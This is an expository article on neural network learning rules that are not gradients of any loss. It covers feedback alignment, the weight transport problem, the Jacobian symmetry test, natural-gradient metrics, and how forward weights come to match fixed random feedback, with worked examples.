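# Neural network learning rules that are not the gradient of any loss, and why training with inexact feedback still works

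## Backpropagation and the weight transport problem

An artificial neural network learns by changing its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit (a "neuron") influences the next. A learning rule is a formula for changing each weight based on the signals available during training. Nearly every network in practical use learns by backpropagation, which calculates how much a small change in each weight would affect the network's error, then shifts each weight in the direction that lowers it. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) report in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* that network designs have multiplied over the decades, but training at the largest scales still relies on backpropagation and its close relatives.

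Backpropagation computes each neuron's share of the error by sending the error back through exact copies of the weights that carried activity forward. No known mechanism in the brain makes such copies, so researchers have proposed rules that don't need them. Some send the error back through random weights, some keep only the signs of the forward weights, and some reverse the update at a portion of the synapses (the connections between neurons). The weight changes these rules produce are generally not the gradient of any function, so the usual explanation of why training works, that each step moves down the gradient of an error measure, does not apply. Training often works anyway, though it fails in some settings. In this literature, "alignment" means geometric agreement between two sets of weights or between two directions of change.

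### The gradient in a network with one hidden layer

Take a network with an input layer, one hidden layer and an output layer, and leave out nonlinearities for the moment. The input is a list of numbers x. A matrix of weights W₀ turns it into hidden activity, h = W₀x, and a second matrix W turns the hidden activity into the output, y = Wh. W₀ and W are the forward weights. Each training input comes with a target output y\*, so the error is e = y\* − y. The loss is a single number for how wrong the network is, here half the sum of the squared errors:

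L = ½ eᵀe

(The superscript T swaps the rows and columns of a matrix, so a column of numbers becomes a row.) The gradient of the loss L contains one slope for each weight, which is the rate at which L changes as that weight increases and the others stay fixed. Gradient descent changes each weight by −η times its slope, where η is a small positive number called the learning rate.

To find the slope for the weight from hidden neuron j to output neuron k, suppose the weight increases by a tiny amount a. Output k then rises by a·hⱼ, its error falls by the same amount, and the loss changes by −a·eₖhⱼ. The slope is therefore −eₖhⱼ, which involves only the two neurons that the weight connects.

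A weight from input i to hidden neuron j acts at one remove. Raising it by a raises hⱼ by a·xᵢ, and this moves every output k by a·Wₖⱼxᵢ, because neuron j feeds all of them. The loss changes by −a·xᵢ times the sum over k of Wₖⱼeₖ. For all the weights at once, gradient descent gives

ΔW = η e hᵀ

ΔW₀ = η (Wᵀe) xᵀ

In backpropagation for the network above, the output update is the error times the hidden activity. The hidden update is the error, multiplied by the transposed output weights, times the input. Intuitively, a hidden neuron gets a positive error term if it excites output neurons that should be more active (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019, *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*).

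Practical networks pass each neuron's summed input through a nonlinear function f. This changes the hidden update only by multiplying it by the slope of f at that neuron's current input, which depends on nothing outside the neuron. With more hidden layers, the calculation repeats, and each layer receives its error signal from the layer above through the transpose of the weights between them.

### One form for many rules

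Each of the two updates is a product of two numbers. One is the activity of the sending (presynaptic) neuron. The other belongs to the receiving neuron and tells it how to change its incoming weights. Call this second number the teaching signal, δ. For the weight from neuron j to neuron i,

Δwᵢⱼ = η × δᵢ × (activity of neuron j)

Baldi, Sadowski and Lu (2016), in *Learning in the Machine*, write backpropagation and its random-feedback relatives in this common form. They also point out that all the synapses onto one neuron share the same teaching signal, which is easy to miss in the matrix notation. The network therefore has to deliver one number per neuron, not one per weight.

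The alternatives to backpropagation still update each weight using the product of presynaptic activity and the error signal δ, but they change how the network computes δ or the sign with which a synapse applies it. Feedback weights, written B, carry the error from the output back to earlier layers.

| Rule | Teaching signal for a hidden layer (before the slope factor) |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | transposed forward weights × teaching signal of the layer above |
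| Feedback alignment (FA) | fixed random B × teaching signal of the layer above |
| Direct feedback alignment (DFA) | fixed random B, a separate one for each layer × output error |
| Sign-concordant feedback | B with the signs of the transposed forward weights but not their sizes × teaching signal of the layer above |
| Reversed signs | as in backpropagation, but some synapses apply the update with the opposite sign |

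With a single hidden layer FA and DFA are the same rule, since there is only one feedback matrix to choose.

### What a synapse has access to

A learning rule is local if it uses only quantities that could plausibly be present at the synapse it changes. Bredenberg and Savin (2023), in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, call locality a slippery concept because biologists do not know all the chemical signals a synapse can use. The activity of the sending and receiving neurons and the current strength of the synapse are clear enough cases of local quantities. Bredenberg and Savin also allow a signal that the brain broadcasts widely, such as dopamine carrying information about reward.

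By this standard the output update ehᵀ is local, provided the target reaches the output neurons. The problem is the hidden update, whose teaching signal contains both the errors eₖ and the weights Wₖⱼ. The errors are at least activity-like, so nerve fibres could carry them back. But the weights are the strengths of synapses on other cells, at the far end of neuron j's output fibre, and neuron j has no evident way to access them.

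*A Theory of Local Learning* (2015) concludes that stacked layers whose learning rules use only local variables can learn interesting representations but not complex input-output functions, even when the top layer has its targets. Information about the targets must therefore reach the deep layers. The simplest way to send it is a single reward number, the same for every neuron. Rules that use such a signal lower the loss, but Bredenberg and Savin note that the performance of REINFORCE, the standard example, decays rapidly as the number of neurons grows, because each neuron's contribution gets lost in the noise from all the others. This is a strong case for giving each neuron its own signal, but backpropagation's version of that signal depends on weights the neuron has no access to.

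### The weight transport problem

Stephen Grossberg, a theorist of biological neural networks, described this difficulty in 1987 and named it the weight transport problem. Grossberg (2020) explains it in *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence*. The network computes an error at the output and sends it down to the level below, and on the way the error has to be multiplied by the weights that the upward connections have learned. Those weights sit at the ends of the upward pathways, and no connection carries them to the downward ones.

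Francis Crick brought the complaint to a wider audience in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989), where he judged most of the neural networks of the day "unrealistic in important respects". According to *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016), he objected that backpropagation, taken at face value, needs information to travel rapidly backwards along axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output. Axons do carry material backwards, but orders of magnitude more slowly than they carry activity forwards, which is too slow for backpropagation.

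Adding a second set of connections from the output back towards the input does not solve the problem by itself, because backpropagation still needs every backward weight to equal its forward partner. Cortex has more two-way connections than chance would produce, but Whittington and Bogacz note that they are not always present, and that where they are, the two strengths would still have to become equal. In addition, a neuron to a good approximation either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them (Dale's law), so if an excitatory and an inhibitory neuron connect to each other, the two weights have opposite signs and cannot be equal.

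It would also not be enough for development to set the weights equal once, because, as Baldi and colleagues stress, the symmetry has to hold throughout learning, while the forward weights keep changing. In *Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem*, Gierlich, Baumbach and colleagues (2026) add that physical synapses vary. Two synapses will respond to the same stimulus by different amounts, so even a matched pair would tend to drift apart. Analog chips built to imitate neurons have the same problem, so it interests engineers as well as neuroscientists.

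Weight transport is only one of the standard objections to backpropagation as a theory of the brain. Whittington and Bogacz also list the lack of a local representation of the error and the fact that real neurons communicate in discrete spikes. A rule that avoids weight transport may leave both problems unsolved.

### Feedback alignment

The simplest change is to put some other matrix where Wᵀ stood. Feedback alignment draws a matrix B at random before training, never changes it, and uses

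ΔW₀ = η (Be) xᵀ

while the output weights learn exactly as before. No information about W has to go anywhere. The first report was Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2014), in *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks*; the journal version followed in 2016.

Their first test used a small linear network with 30 inputs, 20 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, trained to imitate a randomly chosen linear function. When only the output weights learned, the loss hardly fell. A reinforcement method that gave every neuron the same reward made slow progress. Backpropagation quickly drove the loss towards zero, and feedback alignment was just as fast. On handwritten digits, with 1,000 hidden neurons, backpropagation ended with 2.4% errors on the test images and feedback alignment with 2.1%, each averaged over 20 runs. This small advantage is not strong evidence that feedback alignment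 is better. However, these results on easy problems with shallow networks show that useful learning does not require exact copies of the forward weights.

### The alignment angle

The alignment angle θ measures how far a learning rule is from backpropagation. It is the angle between the rule's update, or its teaching signal, and the one backpropagation would give. For two vectors u and v, cos θ = u·v / (|u||v|), where u·v is the sum of the products of matching entries and |u| is the length of u. At 0° the two vectors point the same way, at 90° they are perpendicular, and beyond 90° they partly oppose each other.

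The reason 90° matters is a short calculation, which Bredenberg and Savin use as their basic test of whether a rule improves performance. Let w be all the weights in one list, g the gradient of the loss, and Δw a small change at angle θ to −g. Then

L(w + Δw) ≈ L(w) + g·Δw

g·Δw = −|g| |Δw| cos θ

The second line is negative whenever θ is below 90°, so the loss falls.

The approximation in the first line drops terms that grow with the square of the step length. These terms are negligible if the step is short enough, but how short depends on the angle. At 60° a step yields half the first-order gain of a backpropagation step of the same length, and at 85° about an eleventh, so the curvature of the loss cancels the gain at a much shorter step length. The condition also covers only one step from one setting of the weights, so it does not guarantee that the angle will stay below 90° later in training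 or that the loss will end up low.

Backpropagation sends the hidden layer the teaching signal Wᵀe, while feedback alignment sends Be. The inner product of the two signals is eᵀWBe, which Lillicrap and colleagues require to be positive on average. On a single training example, the angle between the two hidden updates equals the angle between the two teaching signals, because both updates multiply their signal by the same input. Over a batch, the two angles can differ.

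Two hidden neurons are enough to see this at work. Let there be one input, x = 1, with both hidden weights at 0.5, output weights 0.8 and 0.6, and a target of 1.7. The output is 0.7, the error is 1 and the loss is 0.5. Backpropagation sends the hidden neurons the signal (0.8, 0.6). Suppose the random feedback weights happen to be 0.6 and −0.2, so that feedback alignment sends (0.6, −0.2). The second neuron gets the wrong sign, yet the angle is only 55°. Had the draw come out as −0.6 and 0.2, the angle would have been 125°. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step gives:

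| Signal to the hidden neurons | Angle | Loss if only hidden weights change | Loss if both layers change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation (0.8, 0.6) | 0° | 0.405 | 0.355 |
| Random feedback (0.6, −0.2) | 55° | 0.465 | 0.416 |
| Random feedback (−0.6, 0.2) | 125° | 0.537 | 0.488 |
| None | – | 0.500 | 0.451 |

The starting angle varies less in larger networks. Two random directions in a thousand-dimensional space are almost always within five degrees of perpendicular, and Lillicrap and colleagues measured angles of about 90° at the start of training. The angles then shrank because the forward weights gradually came into partial agreement with B.

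The last column of the table shows that the loss still falls with the unlucky draw, from 0.5 to 0.488, even though the hidden weights move in the wrong direction. The output weights follow their true gradient, and their update lowers the loss more than the hidden update raises it. The loss would have fallen further if the hidden weights had not changed. A falling loss is therefore poor evidence that the hidden neurons are receiving a useful signal.

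## How to tell whether a learning rule is the gradient of any loss

The alignment angle compares a rule with the gradient of one particular loss, the error on the task. A rule that differs from this gradient might still be the exact gradient of some other function, and everything known about gradient descent would then apply to it with that function as the loss. Checking the rule's derivatives is enough to rule out every such function at once.

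### The symmetry test

A learning rule changes each weight wᵢ of a network by an amount Fᵢ (leaving out the learning rate) that depends on the current values of all the weights. The rule is gradient descent on a function E if Fᵢ = −∂E/∂wᵢ for every weight.

Suppose such an E exists, and ask how fast Fᵢ varies as a different weight wⱼ moves. The answer is a second derivative of E, taken first with respect to wᵢ and then with respect to wⱼ. For a smooth function the order does not matter (Schwarz's theorem), so

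∂Fᵢ/∂wⱼ = ∂Fⱼ/∂wᵢ

for every pair of weights. The matrix that holds all these partial derivatives, the Jacobian, must therefore be symmetric at every setting of the weights.

The converse also holds. If the Jacobian is symmetric everywhere, one can build E by moving in a straight line from the origin to w and adding up the rule's push along the way:

E(w) = −∫₀¹ F(tw)·w dt

If the Jacobian is symmetric everywhere, every path between the same two points gives the same total, so E is well defined and its downhill gradient is F. A smooth rule on weight space is thus the gradient of some function exactly when its Jacobian is symmetric everywhere. *Backpropagation as Physical Relaxation* (2026) gives this if-and-only-if test and applies it to a network's activity instead of its weights. Activity passes only forward from layer to layer, so the Jacobian's nonzero off-diagonal entries all lie on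 one side of the diagonal. The Jacobian is therefore not symmetric, and no energy function can generate the activity.

If a learning rule's Jacobian is asymmetric at even one point, the rule cannot be the gradient of any differentiable function in a neighbourhood of that point. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2019) uses this test to show that an update from reinforcement learning is not a gradient. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) applies it to evolution strategies, which train a network by trying random changes to the weights and moving towards the ones that score well. The average update can have an asymmetric Jacobian when the random changes are products of thin random matrices, which take less compute in large networks. The proof uses a 2 × 2 weight matrix for which the Jacobian has the form uvᵀ, a column of numbers times a row. This Jacobian is asymmetric because u and v are not parallel.

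### The smallest network

One input with value 1 feeds one hidden neuron through the weight A, and the hidden neuron feeds one output through the weight W. The target is 1, so the error is e = 1 − WA and the loss is ½(1 − WA)². Backpropagation changes the two weights in proportion to

F_A = W(1 − WA)

F_W = A(1 − WA)

The derivative of F_A with respect to W and the derivative of F_W with respect to A both equal 1 − 2WA. Backpropagation passes the test because its updates follow the gradient of a loss.

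Feedback alignment puts a fixed number B where W stood in the first line:

F_A = B(1 − WA)

F_W = A(1 − WA)

Now ∂F_A/∂W = −BA, while ∂F_W/∂A is still 1 − 2WA. The two are equal only on the curve 1 − 2WA + BA = 0 in the plane of the two weights. Every region of the plane, however small, contains points off this curve, so there is no region where feedback alignment is the gradient of a function.

If feedback alignment with B = 1 descended some function E, the drop in E along any path would be the total of the rule's push along that path. Two routes lead from A = 0, W = 0 to A = 1, W = 1. If A rises first, the push on A is 1 throughout, which contributes 1, and then the push on W is 1 − W, which contributes 0.5, for a total of 1.5. If W rises first, the push on W is zero because A is zero, and then the push on A is 1 − A, for a total of 0.5. E would have to fall by both 1.5 and 0.5 between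 the same two points, so no such E exists. For backpropagation, both routes give 0.5, which matches the fall in the loss from 0.5 to 0.

The gap between the two cross-derivatives is 1 − 2WA + BA, which equals e − (W − B)A. When W = B, feedback alignment and backpropagation make identical changes, but the gap is e, which is not zero until the network has learned its task. Agreement at one point does not make feedback alignment a gradient, because the test depends on how the changes respond when W moves slightly. The two rules respond differently because backpropagation's feedback moves with W while B stays fixed.

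### Networks with one hidden layer

In a linear network with one hidden layer, feedback alignment changes the weight from input a to hidden neuron i by (Be)ᵢ times xₐ. Raising the weight from input b to hidden neuron j alters the error, and through it this change, at the rate

−(BW)ᵢⱼ xₐ x_b

Exchanging the two weights changes the rate to −(BW)ⱼᵢ xₐ x_b. The test therefore requires BW, a matrix with one row and one column per hidden neuron, to be symmetric. In backpropagation, B is Wᵀ, and WᵀW is always symmetric. A nonlinear hidden layer adds only factors that stay the same when the weights are exchanged, so the condition does not change.

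*Curl Descent* (Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic, 2025) states this condition and remarks that a random B is unlikely to meet it. *Convergence and Alignment of Gradient Descent with Random Backpropagation Weights* (Song, Xu and Lafferty, 2021) had already noted that, for networks with a nonlinear hidden layer and one output, the update is not the gradient of a modified loss.

With a single output, BW is symmetric only if the forward and feedback weight vectors point in the same direction or in exactly opposite directions. The two-neuron example in the previous section had output weights 0.8 and 0.6 and feedback weights 0.6 and −0.2. The off-diagonal entries of BW are 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and −0.2 × 0.8 = −0.16. These differ, so the rule is not a gradient.

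Symmetry of BW is necessary but not sufficient for feedback alignment to be the gradient of a loss. In the smallest network, BW is a single number and therefore symmetric, but feedback alignment is still not the gradient of any loss. The mismatch is between the input weight and the output weight, and symmetry of BW only rules out mismatches between input weights.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

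"This rule is not gradient descent" can mean that the rule is not the gradient of the task loss, that it is not the gradient of any loss, or that it does not descend at all. These claims differ a lot in strength, and it is not always clear in the literature which one is meant.

It is often harmless for a learning rule to differ from the gradient of the task loss. For example, many networks train with weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. The resulting update is the gradient of a different loss, the error plus a penalty on large weights, so its Jacobian is still symmetric.

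A learning rule can still learn even if it is not the gradient of any loss. Backpropagation with different learning rates for different layers is a common example. In the smallest network, a learning rate of 0.1 for A and 0.2 for W gives cross-derivatives of 0.1(1 − 2WA) and 0.2(1 − 2WA). These differ almost everywhere, so the rule is not the gradient of any function.

The third claim, that a rule is not a descent method, is about whether the loss goes down, and it does not follow from the other two. Take two weights u and v, the loss ½(u² + v²), and the rule

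du/dt = −u − v

dv/dt = u − v

Consider the rule du/dt = −u − v, dv/dt = u − v, with loss ½(u² + v²). The derivative of the first equation's right-hand side with respect to v is −1, and that of the second with respect to u is +1. These would be equal if the rule were the gradient of a loss, so it is not the gradient of any loss. The loss still changes at the rate −(u² + v²), so it falls whenever either weight is nonzero, and the weights spiral toward zero. The symmetric part of the Jacobian moves the weights straight toward zero, while the antisymmetric part only rotates them. This rotation is called the curl term, and no loss can produce it.

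A physical version of this example appears in Niu, Bi and van Wyk (2026), *Reciprocity Separates Gradient Flow from Rotation in Conservative Physical Learning*. Their learner is a network that routes a fixed amount of flow to three outputs. Because the outputs always sum to the same total, the error has two independent directions, the minimum needed for a rotation. They add a controller that rotates the error while shrinking it, and the error on the chosen example falls at a rate that does not depend on the strength of the rotation. Over a step of finite length, however, the rotation can leave the loss higher or lower than a step without rotation would, depending on the local curvature.

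Unlike the spiral, feedback alignment can increase the loss. Song and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees in advance that it reduces the squared error. In the smallest network, its update lowers the loss exactly when A² + BW is positive. With B = 1, A = 0.5 and W = −1, this quantity is −0.75, and in the limit of small steps the loss climbs from 1.125 to about 1.36 before it falls to zero.

### Natural gradient descent

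The example with two learning rates suggests that the symmetry test is too strict for some purposes. The direction of steepest descent is the one in which the loss falls most per unit of distance, so it depends on how we measure distance between two settings of the weights. The ordinary gradient gives this direction when a change of 0.1 counts as the same distance in every weight. If a change in A counts as longer than the same change in W, the steepest direction involves relatively more change in W.

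Natural gradient descent, which Shun-ichi Amari set out in 1998, makes the choice of distance explicit. It uses

dw/dt = −M⁻¹∇L

where M is a symmetric positive definite matrix called a metric. A small step a has squared length aᵀMa, and "positive definite" means that this is positive for every step that is not zero. With M equal to the identity matrix, the rule is ordinary gradient descent. Backpropagation with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.2 is natural gradient descent with the constant metric that has 10 and 5 on its diagonal. The metric may also vary from one setting of the weights to another, and it may change over time.

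Natural gradient descent with metric M reduces the loss if the steps are small, because the loss changes at the rate −∇LᵀM⁻¹∇L, which is negative wherever the gradient is not zero. Conversely, is every rule that reduces the loss a natural gradient for some metric?

### Building the metric

Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, answer yes for a wide class of rules; the journal version, Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2026), appeared in *Neural Computation*. The proof needs only linear algebra. Write y for the negative gradient of the loss and g for the change that the rule makes. The rule goes downhill at this point if yᵀg > 0, that is, if the alignment angle between y and g (which they write ψ) is below 90°. The task is to find a metric with Mg = y, since then g = M⁻¹y = −M⁻¹∇L. They use

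M = yyᵀ/(yᵀg) + Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ

where the vectors uᵢ span all the directions perpendicular to g. Multiply this by g. The sum vanishes, because every uᵢ is perpendicular to g, and the first term gives y(yᵀg)/(yᵀg) = y, as required. M is also positive definite. For any step x, xᵀMx is a sum of squares, and it can be zero only if x is perpendicular to y and to every uᵢ. Being perpendicular to every uᵢ would make x a multiple of g, and g is not perpendicular to y.

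The hidden weights of the two-neuron example illustrate the construction. There y = (0.8, 0.6) and g = (0.6, −0.2), at an angle of 55°. One valid metric has the rows (2.06, 2.17) and (2.17, 3.50). Multiplying it by g gives y up to rounding, so the feedback alignment step is the direction of steepest descent under this metric.

This is one metric among infinitely many, because the uᵢ can be any set of vectors that spans the right directions. Shoji and colleagues prove that every valid metric has the form above, and they work out which is the least distorted. Their measure of distortion is the condition number, the ratio of the metric's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. It compares the squared lengths that the metric gives to equal steps along its longest and its shortest axis. No metric that turns y into g can have a condition number below

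(1 + |sin ψ|) / (1 − |sin ψ|)

and one metric attains this value. The table sets it beside cos ψ, the share of backpropagation's first-order gain that a step of the same length achieves.

| Angle ψ between the update and backpropagation's | Smallest possible condition number | Fall in the loss relative to backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 5.8 | 0.71 |
| 60° | 14 | 0.50 |
| 80° | 131 | 0.17 |
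| 85° | 525 | 0.09 |
| 89° | about 13,000 | 0.02 |

The metric above for the 55° example is the least distorted one, with a condition number of about 10. As the angle approaches 90°, the smallest eigenvalue of the least distorted metric goes to zero and the others grow without limit. At 90° no metric exists.

Whether a metric exists depends on which weights are included. With the unlucky draw of feedback weights in the same example, the angle for the hidden weights is 125°, so no metric exists for the hidden layer alone. The angle for all four weights together is about 83°, so a metric exists for the whole network, with a condition number of at least 270. The full step therefore counts as a natural gradient step, even though the change in the hidden weights alone would increase the loss to first order.

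### Temporary setbacks, finite steps and experiments

Shoji and colleagues call a rule effective if the loss is lower after some length of time m, so that L(t + m) < L(t), even if it rises in between. They replace the loss at time t with its average over the window from t to t + m. This average changes at the rate (L(t + m) − L(t))/m, which is negative, so the average always falls and the construction applies to it. The run in the smallest network where the loss climbed to 1.36 before falling fits this definition if the window is long enough.

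The average at a given setting of the weights depends on where the rule will take them over the next m units of time. The rule therefore descends a function that it helps to define, rather than the task loss. This means we can't use the theorem to find out what a brain-like rule is optimising independently of the rule itself.

Real training moves in finite steps, and for these the natural gradient form is exact if the learning rate stays below a bound proportional to cos ψ and inversely proportional to the strongest downward curvature of the loss. Other things equal, the bound is about 57 times smaller at ψ = 89° than at ψ = 0°. For random updates, such as those from small batches of data, the same argument applies to the average update.

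The paper reports two numerical experiments. The first uses a linear system dθ/dt = Aθ, where A is here an asymmetric matrix whose eigenvalues all have negative real parts. Its solutions settle to zero, but Aθ is not the gradient of any function. Shoji and colleagues computed a quadratic function that decreases along every path, then used it to compute the metric. In the second experiment, they trained a small linear network with feedback alignment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The loss rose on some steps but fell on average, and they tracked the eigenvalues of the metric linking the backpropagation and feedback alignment updates during training. These experiments illustrate the theorem more than they test it, because the formula gives a metric for any update that has a positive inner product with the negative gradient, whatever rule produced it.

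### The earlier theorem, and what happens at the solution

Mathematicians proved the core of this result for continuous time before the question came up for learning rules. A strict Lyapunov function for a system falls along every path until the system comes to rest. *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems* had placed systems with a Lyapunov function in a common class of "linear-gradient systems". Bárta, Chill and Fašangová (2012), in *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, then proved that any continuous system with a strict Lyapunov function is gradient descent on that function in some metric. Shoji and colleagues credit this work and extend it to discrete and random updates and to temporary rises in the loss. They also prove that the formula covers every valid metric and find the smallest condition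 number.

The 2012 theorem provides a metric only where the system is still moving, so it leaves out the points where learning stops. Bárta, in *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, shows that if the paths spiral into a fixed point, no continuous metric includes that point, whichever twice-differentiable Lyapunov function one chooses. At such a point the linearised natural gradient is the matrix −M⁻¹H, where M is the metric and H holds the second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues are always real, but a spiral needs complex ones.

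The best metric for the spiral rule above cannot be extended continuously to the origin. The rule's angle to the negative gradient is 45° everywhere else, so the metric's condition number is only 5.8 at each of those points. But the metric has rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) at u = 1, v = 0, and rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5) at u = 0, v = 1. Each matrix stays the same along its axis, however close to the origin. Niu and colleagues use the same eigenvalue argument to show that their rotating learner is not a smooth gradient flow under any metric near the point where it stops.

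Feedback alignment can behave in this way as well. For a linear network with one hidden layer and one training example, its error obeys

de/dt = −(|h|² I + |x|² WB) e

where I is the identity matrix. With one output WB is a number and nothing can rotate. With two outputs it is a 2 × 2 matrix and may have complex eigenvalues. Suppose that near a solution W is the identity matrix and B has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1). The loss then falls at every moment, and the formula of Shoji and colleagues gives a metric at every nearby point with some error left. But the error spirals to zero, so no continuous metric covers the solution.

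Brooks and Maas (2022), in *Characterisation of gradient flows for a given functional*, determine when a smooth metric exists at the fixed point, under mild conditions. The function must fall wherever the system moves, the system must stop wherever the function is flat, and at those flat points the linearised system must be symmetric when measured with the function's second derivatives. Their theorem assumes that the flat points are isolated and that the function curves in every direction there. Neural networks usually violate this assumption. In the smallest network, every pair of weights with WA = 1 gives zero error, so the solutions form a curve, and the loss has no curvature along it.

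### What is left of "not the gradient of any loss"

The symmetry test and the theorem of Shoji and colleagues do not contradict each other. Feedback alignment fails the test, so it is not the ordinary gradient of any function. But the theorem shows that a rule that fails the test may still be a descent method under a metric that varies with the parameters.

The theorem proves less than the title question, whether all learning is natural gradient descent, suggests. The metric is computed from y and g, so one must already know the update and the gradient of the loss to write it down. For a network with D weights, the requirement Mg = y is D equations, while a symmetric matrix has D(D + 1)/2 free entries. With a thousand weights, that is 1,000 conditions on about 500,000 numbers, so it is unsurprising that some metric fits. The fit does not predict the next step. Predicting that a rule will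 keep learning requires knowing that yᵀg will stay positive, which the theorem assumes rather than proves. The metric would be useful if someone could specify it in advance, from the structure of the network or the physics of the synapse, and then derive the updates from it. This is possible for backpropagation with fixed learning rates for each layer, but so far not for feedback alignment.

The theorem does not cover learning rules that cycle. If the weights return to an earlier setting, every function of the weights returns to its earlier value, so no function can fall throughout the cycle, whatever time window is used to measure the fall. Niu and colleagues give the example of the standard equations for a population playing rock-paper-scissors, in which the shares of the three strategies cycle forever. Ninou and colleagues find such loops in a two-weight network with reversed signs at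 one synapse, and therefore object to reading the theorem as a statement about all learning rules. Shoji and colleagues end by conjecturing that any sequence of updates leading to overall improvement has the natural gradient form. This conjecture would also exclude such loops, since a loop brings no overall improvement.

We can't predict much about whether feedback alignment learns from whether it is the gradient of any loss. Learning depends on whether its update keeps a positive inner product with the negative gradient of the training loss. Because the feedback matrix B never changes, this depends on how training changes the forward weights.

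## How forward weights come to match fixed random feedback

Training with feedback alignment brings the forward weights into partial agreement with B, even though no term in the rule compares the two. This happens because information about B spreads from the input weights to the hidden activity and then to the output weights.

### How B reaches the output weights

Take the linear network with one hidden layer again, and write A for its input weights (W₀ in the first section). On each training example the two updates are

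ΔA = η (Be) xᵀ

ΔW = η e hᵀ, where h = Ax

Suppose all the forward weights start at zero. Every update to A has B as its left-hand factor, so A = BM, where M is η times the sum of the products exᵀ so far. M has one row per output and is a crude first model of the task. Early in training the output is close to zero and the error is close to the target, so Mx is roughly a sum of past targets, each weighted by how similar its input was to x. The hidden activity h = BMx is the crude guess Mx multiplied by the random feedback weights B.

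The output update is therefore ΔW = η e (Mx)ᵀBᵀ. If the guess Mx points roughly the same way as the error e, W grows towards Bᵀ. With a single output, e and Mx are numbers, and if they have the same sign, each output weight moves in the direction of its own feedback weight. Once W resembles Bᵀ, the signal Be resembles backpropagation's signal Wᵀe, and the hidden updates become useful.

In the 2016 paper, Lillicrap and colleagues showed this sequence by training one layer at a time. Their network had 20 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons and 20 outputs, and its targets were quadratic functions of the inputs. They first froze W and trained A, and the error did not fall. They then froze A and trained W. Finally, they froze W and trained A again with the same B and the same rule, and this time the error fell because the change in W had made the hidden updates useful.

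This experiment leaves open whether any trained W would have done as well. Baldi and colleagues tested this more directly on handwritten digits, using a network with four hidden layers. With fixed random feedback, it classified 97.2% of the test images correctly, against 97.9% for backpropagation and 84.7% when only the top layer learned. When they drew new random feedback weights for every small batch of images, performance fell to about the level of training only the top layer. Feedback weights that keep changing don't shape the input weights in a consistent way, so W has nothing to align with.

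They also found that freezing one layer and training all the others with direct feedback often worked worse than freezing that layer and everything below it. This is probably because a frozen layer can't turn towards its feedback weights, so the layers below it keep changing in response to signals that never become useful.

### A relation that holds throughout training

The argument so far is approximate, but in a linear network there is an exact version. Let the steps be so small that training is continuous. On any example, the change in A multiplied by Aᵀ is

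dA Aᵀ = B e xᵀAᵀ = B e hᵀ = B dW

Now add this equation to its transpose. The left side becomes the change in AAᵀ, and the right side becomes the change in BW + WᵀBᵀ. Since the two always change by the same amount, they can only differ by a constant:

BW + WᵀBᵀ = AAᵀ + C

The initial weights determine the matrix C. Lillicrap and colleagues derived this relation in 2014 for their convergence proof. It holds for any inputs and targets, provided the network is linear, the steps are small and both layers have the same learning rate.

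Each diagonal entry of the relation applies to one hidden neuron. Twice the inner product of the neuron's output weights and feedback weights equals the squared length of its incoming weights plus a constant, so the inner product must increase as the incoming weights grow. If all forward weights start at zero, the constant is zero and the inner product can never be negative.

Robertson and Koyejo (2023), in *Implicit Regularization in Feedback Alignment Learning Mechanisms for Neural Networks*, prove that this neuron-by-neuron version also holds in networks of ReLU neurons, which output their summed input when it is positive and zero otherwise. For these neurons, the summed input times the slope equals the output, so both sides still change at the same rate. The result holds for any differentiable loss. With suitable initial weights, the angle between the forward and feedback weights of the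 output layer therefore never exceeds 90°.

The relation does not guarantee that the angle is small, because W can also have a large component perpendicular to Bᵀ. In the full matrix version, the relation determines only the symmetric part of BW. The antisymmetric part is unconstrained, and it makes feedback alignment fail the symmetry test.

### The path of the smallest network

In the smallest network, again with a target of 1 and B = 1, the relation becomes 2W = A² + C. If both weights start at zero, C is zero and the weights follow the parabola W = A²/2. Training stops when WA = 1, which gives A³ = 2, so A ≈ 1.26 and W ≈ 0.79.

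If A and W both start at exactly zero, backpropagation never changes them, because its updates, W(1 − WA) and A(1 − WA), are both zero there. Feedback alignment can leave that point because its update to A is B(1 − WA), which is 1 at the start. If backpropagation starts slightly away from zero, it normally ends near A = W = 1 or A = W = −1, depending on the starting point.

The error e = 1 − WA changes at the rate −(A dW/dt + W dA/dt). Substituting the two updates gives

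de/dt = −(A² + WB) e

The A² comes from the output weight. It is never negative, so learning in the output layer always helps. The WB comes from the hidden weight, and it helps only if W and B have the same sign. These are the values along the path from zero:

| A | W | Error | Output weight's contribution, A² | Hidden weight's contribution, WB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
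| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.26 | 0.79 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.79 |

Learning is slow at first because both contributions start at zero. On this path the hidden weight always supplies one third of the total.

The same formula shows that a solution is stable if A² + WB is positive, because small errors near it then shrink to zero. When W is positive, this always holds. When A and W are both negative, W = 1/A and the condition becomes A² + 1/A > 0, which holds for A < −1. Solutions with A below −1 and W between −1 and 0 are therefore stable even though W has the wrong sign, because the output weight's update reduces the error by more than the hidden update increases it.

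For example, training from A = −2 and W = −0.3 ends at about A = −1.88 and W = −0.53, with no error but with W opposite in sign to B. Lillicrap and colleagues plotted the region of starting points that lead to such solutions and noted that starting near zero avoids this region. For this network, every start less than √2 from the origin ends with W positive.

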